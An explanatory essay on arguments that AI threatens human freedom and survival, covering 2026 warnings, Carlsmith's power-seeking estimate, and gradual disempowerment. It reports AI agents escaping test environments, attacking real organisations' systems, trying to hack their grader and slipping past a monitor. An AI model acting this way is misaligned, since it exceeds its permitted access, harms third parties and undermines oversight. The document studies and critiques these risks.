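# Is AI an existential threat to human freedom and society? The arguments and their critics

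## What the claim says and who makes it

The existential claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) poses a serious risk of human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of people's ability to shape their own future. Its supporters include some of the scientists who invented modern AI, heads of the companies that sell it, philosophers and a few senior officials. Its opponents include other prominent scientists, who find the claim speculative, and writers and campaigners who think the claim itself does harm. The two sides have argued since at least the 2010s, mostly before small audiences until September 2026, when the audience became very large.

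### The warnings of September 2026

Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026 that he shared the concern of "industry insiders" that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He said this in a short passage of his opening statement, *HRC63* (2026), which dealt mostly with war, repression and poverty. He complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over advanced AI, and he asked the countries that host AI to agree on red lines and independent verification. He added that an AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers into leaving it running. Katanich, in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, connects that remark with an incident that became public in July. Agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks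 on their own) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had got out of a supposedly controlled environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. Türk was worried both that nobody would control AI and that very few people would control it, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

The next day Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure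 around it, but not fake. Researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and he thinks private companies should not make such a decision alone. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with Coxon, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

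Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.) He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He also said that today's models carry little risk, according to the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*. He worries instead about a superintelligence that comes out of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. His admission about the plan deserves more weight than the percentage, which is a personal judgement, because it is a first-hand account of the state of the work from the person who runs it.

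Hubinger's chief executive followed on Saturday 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, and gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, because AI was increasingly building its own successors. And the agents in the Hugging Face incident had acted as a devoted collective, attacking targets that had nothing to do with their task and trying to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

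- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting, but his position had still changed. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei had already called AI an existential risk but had thought a slowdown basically impossible, since autocracies would press on. The botnet falls far short of what Hubinger fears. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be a catastrophe, but the world could recover from it. The existential part of Amodei's case is about what a swarm might do some years later if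 the trend continues.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay the same day, but almost nobody who already distrusted the companies did. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who read the essay as a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In October the science writer Philip Ball objected to the whole framing in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. He finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off a political scramble over claims that were years old, and he thinks the industry has taught the public to hear such claims as expert testimony. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who had lamented how news coverage decided who counted as an expert. They have a point, but a more limited one than Ball wants. People who build AI models know things about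 the models' behaviour that outsiders do not, but they have no special knowledge of how parliaments, armies or labour markets will respond, and much of the existential claim depends on that.

Criticism also came from the opposite direction. On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes one of them as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, called this a step in the right direction that did not go far enough in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over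 China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and then a determined effort to reach an international deal. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### Where the claim came from

Ball is right that the substance was old. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine able to improve its own intelligence might set off an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a full argument on that idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the subject respectable in some universities and in the technology industry. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's systems and who later won a Nobel prize, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global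 priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included company heads, but also academics, politicians and philanthropists who did not sell AI. AI researchers never agreed about the threat. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for the same line of work. Hinton and Bengio take the threat seriously, but LeCun has called it "preposterously ridiculous".

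### What "existential" covers

The 2023 statement spoke of extinction, and so did Hubinger. The technical term is wider. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the destruction of humanity's long-term potential an existential catastrophe, and anything that threatens it an existential risk, in the wording that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* reproduces. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides such catastrophes into three cases:

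- **Extinction**: a world without humans.
- **Unrecoverable collapse**: a world without civilisation. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gave the example of a disaster that ruins the environment along with civilisation, so that the survivors cannot rebuild.
- **Unrecoverable dystopia**: civilisation survives, but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

The common element is permanence. People who outlive a dictatorship can start again, even if it lasted forty years and killed millions, but one that could never fall would belong on Ord's list even if it killed no one. Lock-in is the usual name for a state of society that nobody inside it can change any more.

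Some philosophers would rather drop the wider cases. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) rightly objects that both camps use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. It cites Ord's broader view, then proposes that existential risk should primarily mean the risk of extinction, because the debate about AI mostly concerns extinction. This definition is clearer, but it leaves out too much. A permanent world tyranny over eight billion people would not count as existential, and the loss of freedom would be excluded from the discussion. Usage is also less uniform than the paper suggests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies "existential" to a slow erosion of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

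"Loss of control", the phrase that companies and governments tend to prefer, has a similar problem. It usually refers to losing control of the AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong focus, and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, enough disruption can make people lose control even if no machine gains it. The paper accepts that such losses are possible with AI far below superintelligence, and have been possible for a long time. A loss of control in this sense is therefore an existential catastrophe only when it affects the decisions that matter most to humanity and nobody can reverse it.

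### Three meanings of freedom

Whether AI threatens freedom depends a good deal on what freedom is, and political philosophers have at least three answers. The first defines freedom as the absence of interference, so a person is free to the extent that nobody stops them from doing what they want. The second defines it as the absence of domination, an old republican idea that the philosopher Philip Pettit revived in the 1990s. On this view, a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. The standard example is the slave of a kindly master, who may go years without being given an order but still depends on the master's goodwill. The third answer concerns groups, and holds that a people is free when it governs itself, meaning that its members together make the rules they live under and can change them.

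In ordinary politics these three tend to rise and fall together, but AI could separate them. Suppose an AI system governs the world well. It keeps the peace, feeds everybody, cures diseases and censors nothing. People work, worship and marry as they please. The system also controls the police, the power grid and every weapon, and nobody can remove it.

People in this world are free in the sense that the government rarely stops them from doing anything, and by that measure they are perhaps freer than people in any country today. But they are not free at all if freedom means not being dominated. Like the kindly master's slave, they could do nothing if the kindness ended, however long it had lasted. They also no longer govern themselves, because they can only advise the system, even if it holds polls and follows them scrupulously.

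The case is harder to judge if engineers could prove that the system will never act against people's interests, and that nobody, including the system, can change this. The system could then no longer interfere at will, so the charge of domination loses much of its force. The charge about self-government still holds, because people live under rules that they did not make and cannot change, however well they live. The case also changes if humanity voted the system in. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who has a great deal of power over the players but does not disempower them, because they consent and the coach uses the power for their good. Unlike the players, the grandchildren of the people who voted for an irremovable government would not have been asked to consent and could not leave.

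For Swoboda and colleagues, the benevolent government is not an existential catastrophe, because everyone is alive. By Ord's test, the answer depends on whether a comfortable world without self-rule has "little or no value", and reasonable people will disagree about that. Someone who cares only about interference might consider such a world the best outcome AI could bring. The disagreement over AI and freedom is therefore partly about values, and experiments on language models can't settle that part.

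### Three forms of disempowerment

Disempowerment, the loss of people's ability to influence what happens to them and their society, needs the same care. Bales, a philosopher then at Oxford, considers an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power against the will of the people who built them, and distinguishes three things humans might lose.

*Domination* is illegitimate power over people, the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. Bales agrees with Pettit that someone can have such power without using it, and thinks it fairly clear that AI systems would have it after a takeover. He focuses on the more doubtful question of whether they would use it. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

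The benevolent government shows that these can also occur separately. It disenfranchises humanity completely without incapacitating anyone, and it dominates everyone only in the sense of holding power over them that it does not use. Bales defines disenfranchisement for humanity as a species, so a single human dictator who ruled the world through AI would not disenfranchise humanity, since a human would still be deciding. But freedom depends on which people hold power as well as on whether people hold it.

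Extinction is a separate outcome from disempowerment, but Bales links the two. Extinction would end human influence, and losing that influence would remove a safeguard against extinction, because people who want humanity to continue now make many of the decisions that matter. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and he finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extremely strong forms of power, for which the case remains speculative.

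### The routes and the critics

People who fear that AI could end human freedom describe three ways it could happen. In an AI takeover, systems with aims that their developers did not intend gain power over humanity and keep it. In gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues describe, people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without anyone seizing power. In an AI-enabled coup, a few people take power by using AI to do the work of soldiers, officials and other helpers, who could stop a coup today by refusing to take part.

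Critics make three objections. Some, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, regard AI as a normal technology that may transform society but will spread slowly and stay under human control. Others want attention and money to go first to the harm automated systems already do, such as wrongful arrests and wrongly stopped benefits. A third group argues that fear of AI is itself a danger to freedom, because it could justify more surveillance and state control than the technology ever would.

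## The argument that AI systems could take power from people

Researchers who argue that AI systems could take power from people are concerned with which aims a system has, what it can do to achieve them, and whether anybody can stop it. Their argument does not require the system to become conscious and resent its makers, as machines do in films. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, because a system with badly chosen aims can do great harm without consciousness or hostility.

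### From a badly chosen aim to a struggle for power

People find it hard to say exactly what they want. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that his food did too. Developers of modern AI are in some ways worse off than Midas, because they do not write down a system's aims at all. They adjust the system during training until its behaviour scores well on some measure, and they cannot reliably inspect whatever aims it ends up with.

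The next step is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different aims make the same few means useful. A system will usually do better at curing malaria or raising a company's profits if it keeps running, has more money and computing power, and nobody changes its aims. Bostrom listed five such means: self-preservation, protection of one's present aims, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith stated the idea more carefully in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered a system that makes plans and understands how power works in the real world. If it sometimes plans towards aims that its designers did not intend, we should by default expect some of those plans to include gaining or keeping power. This is a general tendency, and particular systems may be exceptions.

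Many forms of misalignment don't involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs the electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, supplies only one of them. People might die, but the failure wouldn't threaten humanity's future. The same system would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or blocked the engineers who tried to disconnect it.

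Engineers normally deal with a faulty machine by finding the fault and fixing it. Unlike nuclear fallout, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup, an AI system that can plan and has unintended aims has a reason to resist correction, since being shut down or retrained would defeat those aims. The more capable the system is, the more likely it is to succeed. It also has a reason to behave well until resistance would work, so good behaviour in testing is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

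Developers could decline to release such a system if they recognised it. But making a system safe usually takes time or money, or reduces its performance, so a company that does it falls behind one that doesn't. Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to release first and put pressure on the rest. Coxon gave much the same account of OpenAI and Anthropic when he resigned. Many versions of the argument, including the one Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, add recursive self-improvement, but Carlsmith's does not depend on it.

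### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith published his report in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He estimated how likely the whole scenario was by 2070 by splitting it into six claims. He gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six gives the probability of the whole scenario.

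| Claim | Probability | Product so far | Final result if this claim were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
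| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The result is about 5%. The last column shows the result when one claim changes and his figures for the other five stay the same. Certainty that safe systems are much harder to build would raise it to nearly 13%, as would certainty that large-scale damage leads to disempowerment. A reader who gave the claim about difficulty only 10% would get 1.3%. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a reader in late 2026 might treat the first two claims in the table as settled, which raises the result to 9.9% without any new worry about alignment.

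Carlsmith based the 40% for difficulty on a distinction between two standards of alignment. A fully aligned system would not misbehave in any physically possible situation, which he thought very hard to achieve. A practically aligned system behaves well in the situations it actually meets. He thought this might not be so hard, because training could remove the power-seeking that developers can see, and ordinary tests should reveal many problems before release. As for disempowerment, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, and a world that had suffered that much could still respond.

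In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, and when he left for a job at Anthropic in late 2025 he wrote of a double-digit probability that AI would destroy humanity's future. He never put much weight on the exact number. When he tried high and low guesses for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate changed with his mood.

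Splitting the argument into separate claims may also bias the estimate. Every extra claim lowers the product, and people hesitate to give any single claim a probability of 95%. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed with the conclusion and called the report clear and well-reasoned, but thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. He gave three claims probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Forecasters with strong records who reviewed the report in 2023 rated the first three claims higher than Carlsmith had, but gave only 5% to the claim about disempowerment and reached an overall estimate near 1%. Since thoughtful people have used the method to reach both 1% and 77%, it does not measure the risk, but it does help locate their disagreement, much of which is about whether people would stop a misbehaving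 system in time.

### The stronger version

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, later made the starkest form of the argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, every human being will die.

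Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training keeps whatever inner drives produce good scores, and those drives may have little to do with what the trainers wanted. Evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented contraception. A superintelligence would likewise pursue ends that nobody chose, few of which would require living people, and it would win any conflict over resources. Engineers in other fields learn from their disasters, but nobody would survive the first real AI disaster to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban.

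The argument depends heavily on an imperfect comparison with evolution. Nobody steered evolution, but developers can test a system, retrain it and choose where to use it. Carlsmith made this point too, though he still found the comparison sobering. The argument is also very hard to test, because it concerns a level of ability that no system has reached. People would survive any failure before that point, so neither a long run of minor failures nor a run of alarming ones would show whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

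### What models did outside their tests

The incidents of 2026 are relevant to the earlier steps of the argument. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. The models had been taking a test of how well they could exploit vulnerable software, and they escaped the test environment by attacking the infrastructure around it. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face had already gone to the police without knowing where the attack came from. The immediate consequences were limited, and many people called the incident a warning shot.

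Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth incident, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. All four took place in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

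The company's first explanation was that the models had taken the real internet for part of the simulation, since their written reasoning kept saying so. In September Anthropic withdrew this. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said. Its researchers had by then rerun the incidents from different points while changing the evidence in front of the models:

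- Claude Mythos 5 had released malicious software that outside systems installed. Clearer signs that the targets were real made it readier to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop.
- An internal research model had broken off its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. In most of the reruns it carried on.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had known that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it attack much less often.

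Anthropic concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing and that they pursued tasks recklessly. This gives the takeover argument some support. Nobody had asked the models to attack strangers, and they did so because access to other people's systems seemed to help with the task, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. These four cases don't support the argument's later steps. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to escape oversight, and in some runs the model tried to abandon the task. Using access for thirty hours to finish an exercise is very different from trying to keep it. However, Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate. Its finding about coordination also covers only Claude, whereas Amodei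 described the OpenAI agents as a collective.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a faulty setup cannot explain the incident.

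When Anthropic recreated one of its scenarios, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models about 30%. All these models were running without their usual safeguards, in exercises where they were told to attack something, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. It may matter more in the long run that one kind of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

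Booth reports that observers saw the Hugging Face incident as the first real case of "loss of control". Chin and colleagues divide control into levels and say that people can lose it at a low level while keeping it at higher ones. By that measure, OpenAI's loss of control over a test did not mean that humanity had lost control of its future.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked such fears in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and again in his essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The essay opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which a superintelligence ends poverty and most disease, then finds people in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Pinker notes that the AI Futures Project considered 2027 the most likely year, which he says is only weeks away, though the passage he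 quotes puts the killing in 2030.

His underlying objection, made in 2018, is that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and does not supply the ends. He argued that humans also have a taste for dominating rivals because both traits evolved in them by natural selection, and that engineers need not combine the two in a machine. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, agrees that people credit machines with human drives they do not have. But he accepts that a system which altered its own code to compete for resources could develop a tendency towards self-preservation, much as organisms survive without any conscious desire to.

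Defenders of the takeover argument can accept Pinker's definition, and they rely on it. If intelligence does not determine a system's goals, it does not make the system kind, and a system that does not value power for its own sake may still seek it as a means. Pinker's objection therefore refutes the film version of the threat but not instrumental convergence, though it does show how heavily the takeover argument depends on that idea. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Power is most useful for large, long-lasting goals, and an agent whose only goal is to book a flight gains nothing by seizing it. The argument therefore depends on whether training will produce systems with large, lasting goals of their own, and Anthropic's four cases contain no sign of such a system.

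Pinker also mocked the Midas problem in 2018. He thought an AI clever enough to remake the world would hardly misunderstand what people had asked for. This is less convincing, because a system can understand what people want without being motivated by it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. It will not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even once it has learned what people mean by "good" and "right". Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident are a modest real example, in which the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway.

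### Human failings and chances to intervene

Some critics grant that AI could do enormous damage but expect people to be the cause. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument from human frailty using interviews and opinion articles. On this view, AI threatens humanity only in combination with familiar human failings, such as careless design, overconfident use and self-interested regulation. Reducing those failings is worthwhile anyway and would also reduce the risk from AI, so there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence and takeovers.

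The four Claude incidents fit the frailty argument well. Somebody misconfigured a test, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. The British testers made no such mistake, although a defender of the argument could call their decision to allow internet access a failing too. Swoboda and colleagues object that if every human decision before a disaster counts as frailty, the argument is trivially true and useless as a guide to action. They add that researchers who each act sensibly could still create a danger together, and that finding out which failings matter most may require the research that defenders of the argument would cut. People also cannot simply decide to be less fallible. Hinton and LeCun disagree so completely about the risk that at least one group of leading experts must be badly wrong. The frailty argument is right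 about many of the remedies, but those remedies are not a reason to stop studying how a takeover might happen.

The checkpoints argument is more optimistic that people would stop a dangerous AI. Pinker wrote in 2018 that the way to deal with a doomsday computer was "don't build one". The neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would have a reason to preserve humanity, because it would need people to supply its electricity, chips and data centres. They added that it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that humanity would pass many milestones on the way there at which it could reconsider. Eric Schmidt, then Alphabet's chairman, asked in 2016 whether people would not notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. By 2023, however, he was warning of an existential risk from AI, mainly from its misuse.

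Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence exists. It could make money on the markets, manipulate people, store copies of itself in many places and become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would itself be a disaster. They have more hope for the checkpoint before anyone builds one, but it requires people to recognise the danger and agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

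Their case against the later checkpoints relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. They infer from it that such a system would get past each obstacle, but they don't show how. Carlsmith examined the obstacles in more detail, noting that chip factories cost billions of dollars, large projects are hard to hide, and defences against hacking also improve. He concluded that a power-seeking system would by no means be certain to succeed. People have also held back from dangerous technology before. Nuclear accidents markedly reduced the use of nuclear power in the United States, and scientists have largely avoided human cloning. But such corrections take time, and they could fail if AI improved faster than governments and companies could learn from its failures. Soares thought there might be very little time, because people would have to learn from an AI that was strong enough to cause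 a frightening amount of harm but still weak enough to stop.

The past year has partly tested the checkpoints argument. The incidents came to light, Anthropic tightened its monitoring, and its newer models behaved better. Amodei called for a slower pace but still rejected a pause. However, detection was slower than the argument assumes. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company did not find it until August.

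## The argument that people could lose influence gradually

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, whereas an AI takeover requires systems with large, lasting aims of their own. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies, governments and consumers would each have good reasons to give one more task to a machine, and that these choices could together leave people with no say over their society.

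The argument starts from why large institutions treat people as well as they do. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. People also influence them without trying, because no economy, army or tax office has ever run without human work and cooperation. A government that starves its workers, for example, loses the taxes they would have paid. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence matters a great deal, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI removed it, deliberate influence would weaken too, since a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

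The argument is consistent with the fact that states have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide while depending on people for everything. The claim is only that people kept some influence even then, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. An automated society might not collapse even if it failed to meet those needs.

### The economy, culture and the state

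Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has barely moved in over a century. People therefore do most of the work of production, mostly for other people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee, which farmers, shippers and baristas supply mainly out of self-interest, because the drinker has money, and the drinker has money mainly because of a job. Earlier machines took over single tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks that machines could not do. Someone using a calculator still had to know which sum to work out. If AI can do that part as well, workers may have no other tasks to move to. If their wages then fall, they will spend less, and companies will have less reason to care what people want.

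The paper describes a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people live off shares or state benefits and may be richer than today, but most economic activity serves purposes they did not choose. In the severe one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable while the economy booms, so a slow loss of influence could end in extinction. The paper also includes a simple model in which wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. Several good years for workers would therefore not refute the argument, which makes it hard to test early.

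The paper defines culture broadly, to include beliefs and customs as well as art, all of which have depended on people to survive. A useful recipe or a fair way of settling disputes tended to spread because it helped the communities that adopted it, and an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can already write songs and essays and act as a friend, tutor or therapist. If AI systems came to create, choose and pass on most of culture, a destructive ideology could survive without human followers. It could also change faster than people learn to resist it. People took decades to become wary of spam and social media algorithms.

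The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. Culture is still the weakest of the three cases. Kulveit and colleagues concede that culture forms people's preferences as well as reflecting them, so it is hard to tell when culture has stopped serving what people want. Measurements of how chatbot users think and decide may eventually help with this.

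States need people to pay taxes, serve as police and soldiers, and administer the law. A government that relies on taxing its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. Police and soldiers can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising, and even a dictator has to find people to staff the secret police. Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply the law. AI could replace people in all these roles. Taxes on companies' AI profits could fund the state, surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could protect it, and software could draft and interpret its laws. Elections might continue and crime might fall, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems what to enact and even how to interpret existing law, and they would lose less by ignoring the public.

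### A state that stops needing its taxpayers

The figures below are invented to illustrate the effect on taxes. They describe a country whose government taxes wages and AI companies' profits at 30% and has no other income.

| Billions of dollars a year | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 700 | 200 |
| AI profits | 20 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 210 | 60 |
| Tax on AI profits | 6 | 150 | 600 |
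| Total revenue | 186 | 360 | 660 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 97% | 58% | 9% |
| Revenue lost if wages fall by a fifth | 36 (19%) | 42 (12%) | 12 (2%) |

Suppose the government considers jailing union leaders and closing newspapers, and the resulting unrest and emigration would cut wages by a fifth. The government would lose almost a fifth of its revenue in the early period but about 2% in the late period, when it would also have more than three times as much money to spend on police.

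The same change affects spending that helps people. A school programme that costs $20 billion a year and raises wages by 15% brings in $27 billion of extra tax in the early period, so it pays for itself. In the late period it brings in $9 billion, so the government would lose money on it, even though it could afford the programme more easily than before.

Voters might respond by demanding a share of the money from AI. If the government in the late period pays households $400 billion a year, they have $540 billion after tax, compared with $420 billion in the early period. They are better off, but about three-quarters of their income now comes from a government that hardly needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, where the state gains economic power over people by making up for the economic power they have lost. If freedom is the absence of domination, these households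 are less free than before, even if the government always pays them on time.

The example covers only financial incentives. Elected politicians also want to win the next election, and courts may stop them from jailing union leaders. The owners of the AI companies might gain the bargaining power that workers lost, and the state would then depend on those owners instead of the public. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, as existing governments that answer less to their citizens.

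### Why the losses would spread

The economy, culture and the state can correct each other, as when voters force the state to restrain companies, but harmful influence can also spread between them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway both governments and public attitudes. A company that replaces its staff with AI can spend the savings on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and replace more people, while its former employees have less money and leverage to oppose it. Remedies in one area can also cause problems in another. A state that regulates culture to protect people from manipulation gains power over what they think. More direct democracy would give people greater control of the state, but would also expose the state more to whatever manipulates them.

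Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat most of those who resist replacing people with AI. A company that has people check every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but not for software. Workers and companies stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, so people become less useful even before the AI arrives. Similarly, a country that keeps people in charge of its army and economy may fall behind one that lets AI run them.

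For these reasons the paper regards limits on AI as mostly "stopgaps". The more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and if only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues still recommend some limits, including human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. They also want statistics on AI's share of the economy, international coordination, and AI delegates that could represent people's interests at machine speed. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

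The argument depends most on the claim about competition, which is more convincing for some institutions than others. A shipping company that refuses to automate can go bankrupt, but courts, public schools and town councils usually don't face that risk and can stay slow for decades if the public wants them to. Competition between countries might also affect these institutions, but that pressure is weaker and takes longer to arrive.

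### Collapse through many smaller harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already described another gradual route. The paper contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which a superintelligence causes abruptly, with "accumulative" ones, in which many moderate harms from AI weaken society's ability to recover until a shock it could once have absorbed makes it collapse. Kasirzadeh disagrees with Ord's claim that a true existential catastrophe must be a decisive moment in history, and compares AI with climate change, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

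She illustrates this with a "perfect storm" in 2040, which she calls MISTER after its components: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, forged videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and people who know they are under surveillance censor themselves.

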